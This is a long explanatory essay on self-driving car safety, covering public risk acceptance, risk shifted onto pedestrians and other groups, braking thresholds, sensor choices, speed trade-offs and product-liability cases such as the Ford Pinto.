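The level of risk people call acceptable poorly predicts what they do. Half of the Korean respondents accepted no more than 10 road deaths per million people a year from human drivers, yet the country had 85, and people kept using the roads. In the Norfolk workshops, some non-drivers asked for a higher standard than that of a careful and competent driver, and one wanted almost perfect driving, but several people in the same group said they would use an automated bus. They had more to gain than most, because public transport in the area is poor.

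Waymo's growth to about 200 million miles a year shows that many people will ride in a driverless car, but not that most would, since a taxi service can grow with a minority of willing customers. Passengers also choose a taxi for its price and convenience. Shariff and colleagues suggest that companies should talk less about safety and more about convenience, because promises of safety draw attention to the danger and make each death look like a betrayal.

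Ridership also doesn't measure how much risk pedestrians and cyclists would accept from the cars around them, because they can't avoid that risk by refusing a ride. Surveys are imperfect, but they are one of the few ways to find out.

### Should public demand set the standard?

If regulators adopted the public's figure, some people would die as a result. If self-driving cars with half the human death rate took over a tenth of American driving, they would prevent about 1,800 deaths a year, based on 2025 road deaths. A rule that self-driving cars must be four times as safe as human drivers would keep those cars off the road.

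Several findings support the view that this demand is a harmful bias. People overrate their own driving and struggle with small probabilities. Participants in the vaccine experiment accepted more risk overall to avoid a small chance of betrayal. News coverage adds to the distortion. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and Shariff and colleagues say none of the others received nearly as much attention as the person killed in Tempe. They conclude that policymakers should understand the public's more irrational biases but resist them. Bonnefon considers it morally acceptable, and even imperative, to use self-driving cars to save lives.

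Others object to treating the public as simply irrational. *Science, Values, & Risk* describes a contrast between experts' "real" risks and public perceptions that critics dismiss as emotional and foolish, and calls for a new approach. People would still have some of their reasons for demanding more safety even if they understood the statistics perfectly.

**Control** is one of them. An attentive driver, who crashes about a third less often than average, would take on more risk by switching to a car only 20 percent safer than average, so refusing it is sensible. Bonnefon accepts this argument but adds that most people who make it overestimate how well they drive.

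Consent matters most to people outside the car, who have not chosen to ride in it. Starr found that people tolerate less risk when they have not chosen it, so a survey answer that would seem overcautious from a passenger may be quite reasonable from a pedestrian.

**Trust** is the explanation with the best support in the experiments, where distrust, not dread, explained why people accepted less risk. Hardly anyone can check a company's safety figures. Someone who suspects a company of exaggerating its cars' safety fourfold would need to hear "four times as safe" to believe the cars were even as safe as human drivers. For that person, the extra safety the public asks for makes up for unreliable information.

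People care about accountability as well as the number of deaths. Drivers in the Leicester workshop wanted to know what would happen after a crash. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, imagines a car that is unusually likely to hit highway construction workers. Such crashes would be too rare to change the average risk much, but Burton doubts that courts or the public would tolerate them. People can understand the average and still object to avoidable deaths of this kind.

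The third study by Shariff and colleagues is consistent with both readings. Participants may still have demanded safety after the warning about self-ratings because the bias is hard to correct, or because the demand never depended much on self-ratings. The British workshops slightly support the second reading. If ignorance alone caused the demand, it should have faded as participants learned more, but they still rejected the average driver as a standard. However, the organisers chose the information, and 84 participants are too few to settle the question.

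Even if the concerns are reasonable, that does not mean regulators should adopt the number, because it varies too much with the question. The same Chinese survey produced a ratio of about 4 when the comparison was with the risk people accepted from human drivers, and 376 when it was with the actual death rate. Liu and colleagues say their thresholds are not ready for use in regulation. The number also does not address distrust of the companies. People who distrust them may be less reassured by a car that its maker calls five times as safe than by one that an independent body has certified as three times as safe. An experiment that varied who vouched for the figure could test this.

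Public opinion is therefore a better guide to the conditions for allowing the cars than to the required crash rate. Independent certification, published safety data and clear responsibility after a crash would address many of the concerns raised in the workshops, and would lead to far fewer deaths than waiting for a hundredfold improvement. People who want near perfection can decline to ride, but that is no reason to stop willing passengers, as long as the cars do not increase the danger to anyone else.

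The British government has taken roughly this course. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister Simon Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the research on public perceptions supports the development of the safety principles. The draft sets the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is higher than the average driver that participants rejected but lower than the near perfection that a few wanted.

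## Can fewer deaths in total justify more risk for some people?

Many of the public's demands concern who gets hurt, which a crash rate does not show. A fleet could halve the number of road deaths and still make the roads more dangerous for children or pedestrians. Risk transfer is a change that lowers total harm while raising the risk to an identifiable group. Risk concentration means that the remaining harm falls mainly on one group or follows one pattern, even if nobody's risk has risen. Neither is a good reason to ignore the total, because rejecting a car that would save lives also leads to deaths. But makers can often remove the extra risk while keeping most of the benefit, so society may rarely have to choose between reducing total deaths and protecting a particular group.

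### The case for counting only the total

If every life counts equally, a self-driving car that prevents 1,000 deaths and causes 100 is better than no self-driving car. Refusing it leads to 900 more deaths, and those people count equally even though nobody can name them in advance. There is also no particular reason to think the present distribution of risk is fair. Human drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in the United States in 2022, and a rule that only stops each group's risk from rising would make that number the baseline.

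The argument is stronger if nobody knows beforehand whom the cars will save or kill. Everyone then has a reason to accept the cars, including the people who will later die. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) compares this to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody can tell in advance who they will be, and the programme lowers each person's overall risk. The commission thinks the same reasoning could justify programming cars to minimise the number of victims, as long as this reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

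That condition is very strict, since even an excellent car will help some people more than others. A weaker version would require only that everyone's risk falls. A car still fails this version if some people can tell in advance that it will raise their risk. A useful test of any objection to a car is therefore whether the objection would still hold if the new victims were drawn at random from the whole population.

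### Children on crossings

Koopman imagines that self-driving cars replace all human drivers overnight and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone who still dies is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but he thinks the public would care far more about the 10,000 dead children than the 30,000 lives saved.

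If the 10,000 deaths were spread randomly across the population, the average American's risk would fall from about 11.8 to 2.9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If all the victims were among the country's roughly 54 million school-age children, those children's risk would be 18.5 per 100,000, which is higher than the average American's risk now.

However, everyone passes through childhood, so the risk can also be compared over a lifetime. In Koopman's imagined world, a child's risk of death adds up to about 1 in 400 over 13 school years, while a lifetime at today's average rate carries a risk of about 1 in 110. A newborn would therefore be safer in that world than in the real one. Children already at school would still be worse off, but the lifetime figures weaken the objection based on the concentration of risk alone.

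The example is persuasive largely because the cars speed and run red lights. If the victims were random adults, people would still ask why the maker had not fixed the cars. In another example from Koopman and Widen, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but every remaining death happens because a self-driving car rolls through a stop sign. Pedestrians as a group are much safer, so risk has not shifted to them. The objection is to driving that a court would punish in a person. Koopman and Widen argue that saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a person for committing one homicide.

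### Passengers and pedestrians

Goodall's example, which Koopman and Widen quote, is a better test of risk transfer. A self-driving car kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, for a net saving of 900 lives. Most people are sometimes occupants and sometimes pedestrians. If a person's risk depends only on how much they ride and walk, relative to the average, the change in it is proportional to

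100 × walking − 1,000 × riding

Someone who walks an average amount is therefore safer unless they ride in cars less than a tenth as much as the average person. The people who would face more risk hardly ever travel by car, many of them because they cannot afford to. If the 100 extra deaths were instead spread randomly across the population, everyone would be safer and the objection would no longer apply.

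Koopman gives a starker version, in which affluent passengers face no risk while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. On the 2022 figures, about 22,600 pedestrians would die each year but nobody else would, so total deaths would still fall by more than 17,000. Unlike children, who grow up, people who cannot afford the rides may stay in the higher-risk group for life, with three times the risk and nothing in return. This is the hardest of these cases for someone who counts only total deaths, because the people made worse off know who they are and have no self-interested reason to agree.

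### Several conditions instead of one score

One response is to keep a single score but give some deaths more weight. In Goodall's example, a pedestrian's death would have to count more than ten times as much as an occupant's for the car to fail on that score. Koopman doubts that anyone could justify such weights. He asks whether a pedestrian's death should count double or triple, whether a child's should count for more, and whether preventing one passenger's death would entitle a car to ignore some red lights.

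He prefers what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means setting a minimum for each requirement and accepting any design that meets them all. People shut in a room need both air and water, and extra air does not make up for a lack of water. In May 2026, Koopman proposed these conditions for a self-driving car:

1. **Positive risk balance:** it causes no more harm than comparable human-driven cars.
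2. **Defensive driving:** it avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would.
3. **No risk transfer:** it does not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users.
4. **Absence of unreasonable risk:** it has no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall.
5. **Road rules:** it obeys them unless a reasonable driver would have good reason not to.
6. **No negligence:** it does nothing that could cost a human driver their licence.
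7. **Standards:** it conforms to the industry's safety and security standards.
8. **Transport as a whole:** it does not increase deaths per person by adding traffic or drawing people away from safer transport.

Separate conditions for each group prevent benefits to a large group from offsetting added risk to a small one. They still require someone to judge how large a "substantive" increase in risk is, and that judgement partly determines how much each group's risk counts, as a weight would. The list of groups can also grow without limit. Koopman and Widen mention road workers, cyclists, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing, among others. If a regulator tested 20 independent groups with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each, a car that was equally safe for everyone would have a 64 percent chance of failing at least one test.

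Deaths within one group are even rarer than deaths overall. American drivers kill about 0.23 pedestrians per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it kills fewer. That is nearly five times Waymo's total mileage up to June 2026. In practice, regulators would have to check the third condition using injury data and tests.

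### What rejecting a car costs

If Goodall's figures are annual and no better car is available, rejecting the car results in 900 more deaths a year, or 75 a month. Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding risk transfer may limit the technology's safety benefit. Koopman says public acceptance will start with cars that meet the other conditions, even if they save somewhat fewer lives.

The number of lives lost by delaying the car depends mostly on how quickly engineers can fix the problem. If they remove the extra danger to pedestrians in a month, the car will save 1,000 lives a year instead of 900, and after nine months the extra lives saved will make up for those lost during the delay. Allowing the car at once and fixing it while it is in use would save even more lives, provided that the maker does fix it. A firm condition gives the maker more reason to do so than a lower total number of deaths,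 which the car achieves without the fix.

A car can also be approved with restrictions. In Koopman's school example, keeping the cars out of school zones would prevent all 10,000 deaths and keep most of the benefit. If neither a restriction nor a repair would work, refusing a car that saves 900 lives a year is much harder to defend, especially if nearly everyone's own risk falls.

Some conditions should also be applied less strictly than others. Conforming to an industry standard is mainly evidence that a car will be safe, so it matters a great deal for a newcomer with no safety record. But failing to conform would be a poor reason to withdraw a fleet that had already proved safe for every group.

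### The European recommendations

An independent group of 14 experts advised the European Commission in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) that self-driving cars should not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving, and that no category of road user should face more risk than before. Under this recommendation, the report's first, cleaner air or less congestion cannot compensate for an increase in harm. The recommendation applies to each new model or software update, so a company cannot use the good record of its older cars to offset a worse record for a new model or update.

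Checking every update is difficult but possible for large groups such as pedestrians. Over the distance that Waymo's fleet covers in a month, human drivers would have about six crashes that injured a pedestrian, and the chance of their having one or none is only 2 percent. A month with at most one such crash would therefore be good evidence that the new version was safer for pedestrians than human drivers are. A month would provide almost no information about the risk to wheelchair users.

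The fifth recommendation suggests using the cars to reduce existing inequalities, as well as preventing new ones. Researchers would compare each group's share of deaths with its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists' share of deaths were far higher than their share of time, regulators could require cars to slow down near them and leave them more room, even if that left less room for other road users. The experts add that the total harm to those other groups must not rise above its present level. They say this would correct an inequality that partly results from how people drive now, without valuing a cyclist's safety more highly than anyone else's.

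Someone who counts only total deaths could object that the same effort might save more lives elsewhere. Suppose one software change would prevent 50 cyclist deaths and another would prevent 80 occupant deaths. If the manufacturer could make only one change, putting cyclists first would result in 30 more deaths. The objection doesn't apply if the manufacturer can make both.

### When a collision is unavoidable

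Philosophers' best-known version of the problem is the trolley dilemma, in which a car cannot avoid a crash and can only choose whom to hit. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving set several rules for such cases:

- The car must protect people before animals or property.
- It must not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset one victim against another, although general programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
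- People who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

Offsetting victims against one another is hard to separate from reducing the number of injuries. The commission distinguishes them by when the decision is made. A general rule written in advance can lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be hurt, while a choice in an emergency sacrifices a particular person. But software carries out its general rules in emergencies, so the same line of code can count as either. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them. It also held that riding in a car does not oblige anyone to sacrifice their own life, but that the car must not sacrifice a bystander to save its passengers.

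Koopman and Widen suggest a simpler rule until people agree on a better one. Once the software predicts that the car will hurt someone, it may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but it may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. A car heading for a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. The rule would sometimes lead to more deaths, but engineers can build and test it without ranking people.

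Such dilemmas should be rare. Koopman and Widen point out that a car that often faces them probably has a more serious safety problem. The European experts treat dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management, partly because it is hard to say when one begins. By default, they would accept a car's behaviour in a dilemma if the car had followed their principles throughout and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation.

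### How ordinary driving distributes risk

A car distributes risk on every trip through its speed, following distance and position in the lane. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, argue that focusing on extreme dilemmas obscures these everyday choices, which together determine how safe the streets are. Their software repeatedly chooses a target speed and a sideways position. They train it to make good progress while keeping the expected harm to everyone nearby below a limit.

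Speed and distance matter so much because the people in a collision do not share the harm equally. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate injuries from each party's sudden change in speed. If the other party is standing still,

change in speed = impact speed × other party's mass / combined mass

When a 1,600 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 30 mph, the pedestrian's speed changes by nearly 29 mph and the car's by little more than 1 mph. Planning software designed to protect only the car's passengers would therefore give little weight to keeping away from pedestrians.

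Geisslinger and colleagues define each person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a taxi with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The taxi can pass close to the cyclist, pass wide by crossing the centre line, or wait. The probabilities in this invented example are per million such encounters.

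| Option | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Pass wide | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Wait behind | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the taxi has to pass, a planner that minimises total risk passes close, and so does a selfish one. A planner that minimises the highest individual risk passes wide, which cuts the cyclist's risk by 70 percent and raises total risk by 10 percent. But "worst case" can also mean the greatest possible harm, however unlikely it is. Geisslinger and colleagues include a term for this harm, and here it would favour the close pass, because a head-on crash does more harm (0.8) than hitting the cyclist (0.6).

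Waiting is the safest option on every measure, and its only drawback is the delay. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore add a maximum acceptable risk, which the car may exceed only if it has no other option. With a limit of 2 per million for each person, the taxi would have to wait. They leave society to decide the limit and the weights.

If a fleet met this situation 100 million times a year, always passing close would cause 1,000 collisions with cyclists. Always passing wide would cause 300 collisions with cyclists and 300 head-on crashes, and always waiting would cause 100 low-speed collisions with cyclists. A software setting would therefore determine who got hurt in hundreds of crashes, even though no single pass looks like a moral dilemma.

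Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one in 2,000 simulated situations. Among the 100 highest risks to each group, their planner posed much less danger to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one did, and the risk to the car itself was similar. In the simulated crashes, however, the two planners did similar amounts of harm to other road users. There were few crashes, and the other road users did not react to the car, so these results are only weak evidence about real streets.

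Their full method also gives less weight, though never zero, to people who cause the danger by breaking traffic rules. This would discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars that they know will stop, but it would also have reduced the weight given to Elaine Herzberg, who crossed outside a crosswalk in Tempe. Children break traffic rules without understanding the danger, so the lower weight could shift risk onto a group that most people want to protect.

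Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger's planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. Another driver who hasn't seen the car, for example, cannot prepare for what it does next. In 683 simulated situations, they compared a selfish planner with one that balanced the car's own risk against the risk from other road users' points of view. The balanced planner increased the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. A planner that considered only the others did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently protecting other road users better.

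The balanced planner shifts risk onto its passengers relative to a selfish car, but not necessarily relative to human driving, the European experts' benchmark. If a selfish car cut its passengers' risk by 80 percent compared with human driving, a balanced planner that added 8.7 percent to the remaining risk would still cut it by about 78 percent.

### Pedestrians and cyclists in Waymo's record

The largest crash record shows no sign that risk has shifted from passengers to people outside the car. Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles are each more than 80 percent below its human benchmark. If these reductions also hold for deaths, Goodall's trade-off between occupants and pedestrians does not arise for this fleet.

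Smaller groups could still be worse off. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate. Even if all seven had involved children, children would have done worse than with human drivers only if they normally made up less than 8 percent of the 93. The record therefore rules out a large shift of risk onto any sizeable group of pedestrians, but not onto wheelchair users or road workers, who might account for only one or two of the 93. Tests of whether the cars detect these groups as reliably as everyone else would be better evidence.

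## How should makers weigh safety against other aims in the design?

Makers determine much of a self-driving car's risk before it carries a passenger, when they choose its sensors, its speed and how readily it brakes. Each choice trades safety against another aim, such as a smooth ride, a low price or a short journey, so some risk from the design is unavoidable. That risk is hard to defend when the maker knew of a safer design and could have used it with little loss to those other aims, even if the car crashes less often than human drivers.

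### When to brake

A self-driving car often detects something that might be an obstacle but is probably a plastic bag, a puff of steam or a sensor error. If the car brakes hard every time, cars behind will run into it, but if it waits until it is certain, it will sometimes hit a person.

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that the obstacle is real. Call the cost of failing to brake for a real obstacle C_miss, and the cost of braking for nothing C_false. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Braking is better when

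p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If C_miss is 500 and C_false is 1, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2 percent. The car should therefore brake hard even if the estimated chance that something is there is only 0.3 percent.

Those figures are invented but plausible. If a rear-end crash has a harm of 200 on the same scale, and one needless stop in 200 causes such a crash, the average harm from a needless stop is 1.

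The next table applies these costs to an imaginary fleet. Over 10 million miles, its software detects 100,000 objects that each have a 0.01 percent chance of being real, 10,000 with a 0.1 percent chance, 1,000 with a 1 percent chance, 100 with a 10 percent chance and 100 with a 90 percent chance. About 130 of them are real, and a car hits a real one only if it does not brake.

| Brake if the probability exceeds | Needless stops | Rear-end crashes they cause | Obstacles hit | Total cost |
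|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.05 | 40 | 20,010 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.5 | 30 | 15,100 |
| 0.2% | 1,090 | 5 | 20 | 11,090 |
| 0.05% | 11,080 | 55 | 10 | 16,080 |
| 0.005% | 111,070 | 555 | 0 | 111,070 |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 0.2 percent prevents ten collisions and causes about five rear-end crashes. Lowering it again to 0.05 percent prevents ten more collisions but causes 50 more rear-end crashes.

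A car can also brake gently while its sensors gather more data. Needless gentle braking does less harm than needless hard braking, so the car can start it at a lower estimated probability of danger. Uber's one-second delay, by contrast, held back hard braking until the estimated probability was higher.

The right threshold also depends on whether a person is watching the road. Betschinske and colleagues analyse a limit on needless automatic braking, set at the human rate of rear-end collisions. That limit makes sense for driver assistance. If an attentive driver would catch 95 percent of the obstacles the system misses, C_miss falls from 500 to 25 and the threshold rises to 3.8 percent.

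A driverless car has no driver to step in when it misses an obstacle. On Waymo's streets, human drivers are in about six rear-end injury crashes per 10 million miles. Even if the limit were ten times that number, to allow for minor crashes, the fleet in the table could make only 60 needless stops. To stay within that limit, it would need a threshold near 50 percent and would hit twice as many obstacles as it does at 0.2 percent.

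C_false should include rear-end crashes, even though the law usually blames the driver behind. Koopman and Widen point out that a fleet could have twice as many of these crashes as human drivers without ever being at fault. They would require a fleet to do better than human drivers both on the crashes it causes and on all crashes together. Waymo's record suggests that a fleet can meet both requirements.

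### Caution that blocks the road

A needless stop does more harm the longer it lasts. If blocking a lane for ten minutes counts as 50 on the scale above, the car should stay put that long only if the chance of an obstacle is above 50/550, or about 9 percent. So a car that is right to brake for a 1 percent chance of an obstacle should not stay stopped for ten minutes unless a second look makes the obstacle seem much more likely.

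Koopman lists cases in which a robotaxi lowers its own risk but raises the risk to others, such as stopping in a lane and blocking emergency vehicles, or blocking junctions during a power cut. These events can kill people but rarely show up in crash rates. Suppose one long stop in 1,000 delays an ambulance or fire engine, and one such delay in 100 leads to a death. Each long stop would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, about the same as 900 miles of average American driving.

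Stopping can also endanger the car itself. Koopman and Widen describe an example based on a real crash. A robotaxi turned across oncoming traffic at night because its software predicted that a speeding car would slow down and turn off. When that car kept going straight, the robotaxi made an emergency stop in the other car's path, and the collision injured several people. Waiting a few seconds before turning would have prevented the crash.

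Koopman and Widen want makers to take into account whatever may happen after a car stops, including a collision with a train and the disruption of emergency services. The car needs a suitable place to stop. Waiting before it enters a junction, or creeping to the kerb at walking pace, is usually safer than stopping wherever it happens to be.

### Are cameras enough?

Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, while Waymo's also use radar and lidar. Cameras are cheap, and every self-driving car needs them to read signs and traffic lights. People drive by sight, so vision can in principle be enough. Adding a second kind of sensor also means that readings will sometimes conflict, and the software then has to select which one to use.

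The main argument against relying on cameras is that glare, darkness or dirt can affect all of them at once. Cameras also estimate distance from an image, whereas lidar measures it directly and supplies its own light. People sometimes crash because they fail to see things, so the fact that they drive by sight is not very reassuring.

How much a second sensor helps depends on whether the two fail together:

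P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses when the camera has missed)

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. If the lidar fails half the time that the camera does, for example because of heavy rain, both will miss one in 2,000. Adding the second sensor therefore cuts misses by a factor of 1,000 in the first case but only by half in the second. To get this benefit, the car must brake when either sensor reports an obstacle, so it will brake for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both sensors agree, it will miss more pedestrians than it would with one sensor.

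The crash record does not settle the dispute over lidar. Waymo has shown that a fleet with cameras, radar and lidar can be very safe, but not how much of that safety comes from lidar. No camera-only fleet has published a comparable driverless record. Extra sensors are also no help if the software mishandles their data. In Tempe, Uber's radar detected Elaine Herzberg well before the impact that killed her. Makers with all three sensors could test lidar's contribution directly by replaying their recordings without the lidar data and counting how many more objects the software misses.

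Whether a sensor is worth its price depends on the value of preventing a death. American regulators use the value of a statistical life, which Viscusi (2015) illustrates with wages in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*. If workers each receive an extra $910 a year for accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure at the time.

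At that value, the $1,000 sensor in the earlier example, which prevents 0.0006 deaths over 300,000 miles, is worth up to $5,460, plus the value of the injuries it prevents. On a private car that covers 100,000 miles, it is worth $1,820. If the car's fatality rate is already ten times lower and the sensor reduces it by the same proportion, it is worth $546 even over 300,000 miles. Whether the sensor is worth its price therefore depends on how far the car will drive and how safe it already is.

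### Faster journeys

A five-mile trip takes 12 minutes at 25 mph and 10 minutes at 30 mph. The faster car is more dangerous because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. If two cars start braking equally hard at the same point, one from 25 mph and the other from 30, the second is still travelling at nearly 17 mph where the first one stops.

If passengers value their time at $20 an hour, the two minutes are worth 67 cents. At the average American death rate of 2025, the risk of death on the trip amounts to a cost of 50 cents, so driving faster would appear worthwhile even if it doubled the risk. For a car with 80 percent fewer deaths, that cost is only 10 cents, and doubling the risk adds only another 10 cents. The safer a car is, the more tempting it is to trade some of that safety for speed. The faster version would still have 60 percent fewer deaths than average, and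 customers comparing it with human drivers might never notice the lost safety.

The calculation ignores who gains and who loses. The passenger gets the two minutes, but pedestrians and cyclists bear part of the added risk. A maker that sells a faster or more assertive driving mode therefore makes money partly by putting other people at risk. It could avoid this by setting the normal mode at the highest risk acceptable for people outside the car and letting passengers choose only gentler driving.

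Breaking traffic rules to save time is even harder to defend. Tesla had to recall cars whose software let them roll through stop signs. Koopman and Widen argue that makers who find a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it instead of programming cars to ignore it. If the law were changed publicly, pedestrians would at least know what to expect.

### How courts judge a design

After an injury, an American court may have to decide whether such a choice made the car defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. This works well for obvious failures, since anyone would expect a self-driving car to stop for a person on a crossing in daylight. The test is hard to apply to a braking threshold because ordinary consumers don't know whether 0.2 percent is too high.

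The risk-utility test weighs the danger of the design against its benefits. In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a case about a loading machine, the California Supreme Court allowed injured people to use either this test or the consumer-expectations test. Jurors applying the risk-utility test can consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what new problems it would have caused. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

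Other states make the injured person prove more. In 1997 the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law, adopted a rule requiring the injured person to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk. *Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design* calls this requirement the most controversial part of the Institute's work on product liability. Clune (2024) argues for keeping the consumer-expectation test, partly because the Institute's rule lets judges dismiss cases before a jury can weigh the evidence.

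An alternative software design can differ from the original by a single number. An injured person's expert could rerun the crash with a threshold of 0.05 percent and show that the car would have stopped. The maker could answer that the same change would cause 50 more rear-end crashes for every 10 collisions it prevented. A fair trial needs both results, and usually only the maker has the data to produce the second. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the maker, as California does.

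### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto, a small American car of the 1970s, is the best-known example of a maker weighing lives against money. In the popular version, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than making an $11 improvement to each Pinto, so it left the improvement out. Even a law journal article, MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, says that Ford rejected the $11 change on the basis of such an analysis.

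Ford did write a memo with an $11 figure. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces its calculation:

benefit = 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million

cost = 12.5 million cars and light trucks × $11 = $137 million

But the memo was part of Ford's case against a proposed federal standard, and it dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, while the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end crashes. According to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary of a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz, the memo covered American cars in general and left out what Ford might pay in lawsuits.

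Regulators routinely make this kind of calculation. The weak point in Ford's version was the low value it used for a life. The change would have justified its cost if preventing a death was worth at least about $690,000. The Department of Transportation later used a value of $9.1 million, which is roughly $1.7 million in 1973 dollars, adjusted for inflation alone. At that value, the benefits would have been more than twice the cost.

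Correcting the story does not clear Ford. In May 1972, a new Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 mph. The Pinto caught fire, killing its driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) sets out the evidence in the light most favourable to the victims, as appeal courts do after a jury has sided with them. Ford's own crash tests had punctured the fuel tank at 21 mph. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a rear-end crash at 34 to 38 mph.

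The trial judge excluded the famous memo. Jurors instead heard a former Ford executive testify that senior managers knew about the danger and put off the repairs to save money. They also saw an internal report on the savings from delay. They awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the reduced award, finding substantial evidence that Ford had acted in "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury. It reasoned that without punitive damages, a company might find it cheaper to compensate victims than to repair a defect.

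The rollover memo and the Pinto decision differ in who knew about the trade-off between safety and cost. The memo went to a regulator, which could challenge the company's figures before deciding on a rule for everyone. Pinto buyers did not know about the crash tests, so they could not refuse the risk or pay $15.30 to reduce it.

Juries may punish a company for weighing safety against cost, even if it does so carefully. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a car accident case. They were more likely to award punitive damages when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. They also awarded more when the company had used a higher value of life, as government agencies do, probably because they took that number as a starting point. Viscusi also describes a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury ordered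 General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a Chevrolet fire, partly because the company had compared fire risks with the cost of design changes.

Viscusi argues that carmakers learned from such verdicts not to analyse safety at all. His example is General Motors' faulty ignition switch, which the company linked to 13 deaths. Its 315-page investigation of the failure mentions no study of the switch's safety. The connection to the verdicts is plausible but hard to prove, since a company can neglect safety for many reasons. The $35 million fine for failing to report the defect may also have been too small to matter. Valued at $9.1 million each, the 13 deaths come to $118 million.

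A company that makes self-driving cars cannot hide how it weighs safety against other aims by keeping no written record. If its cars are programmed to brake when the estimated chance of an obstacle reaches 1 percent, that threshold implies that hitting an obstacle is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, and a lawyer can work that out from the code. The company is better off choosing the ratio deliberately and recording its reasons. Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies that do this. Protection from punitive damages seems reasonable if the company valued each life at least as highly as the government does and then made the changes its analysis supported. Victims should still receive compensation, because otherwise the company would have little reason to look for better designs.

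### "A human would have done worse"

Suppose a self-driving fleet prevents 100 deaths a year but causes five through a known fault at railway crossings. Its maker can defend leaving the fault in place by pointing to the 95 lives saved overall if every available repair would cause more than five deaths elsewhere. That defence fails if a software change would prevent the five deaths without causing others, because the maker could then save 100 people instead of 95.

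California law gives the maker's argument some support. In Daly v. General Motors (1978), the California Supreme Court held that jurors should judge a design as a whole, including its safety features, because a design that is safe in one situation may be more dangerous in another. This lets a maker argue that a lower braking threshold would have caused more crashes. But the ruling does not excuse a fault that the maker could have removed separately, even if the car is safe on average. In the Pinto case, the appeal court also refused to let jurors consider how the car compared with the average quality of other cars.

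A maker can also argue that a human driver would have done worse in that particular crash, which is relevant if the claim is that the car drove carelessly. Koopman and Widen think the computer should meet the same standard of care as a person, and that the maker should be responsible when it falls short. By that standard, the car was not careless if a careful driver could not have avoided the crash.

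The comparison with human drivers is a poor answer to a claim that the design was defective. A car's lidar might detect a man on an unlit road in time to stop, but its software might delay braking for a second to avoid false alarms. A human driver would not have seen him, yet the car could have saved him. Koopman would ask whether the car did everything reasonable to avoid the crash. If a car never had to do better than a human driver, its maker would have little reason to use the abilities that make it safer.

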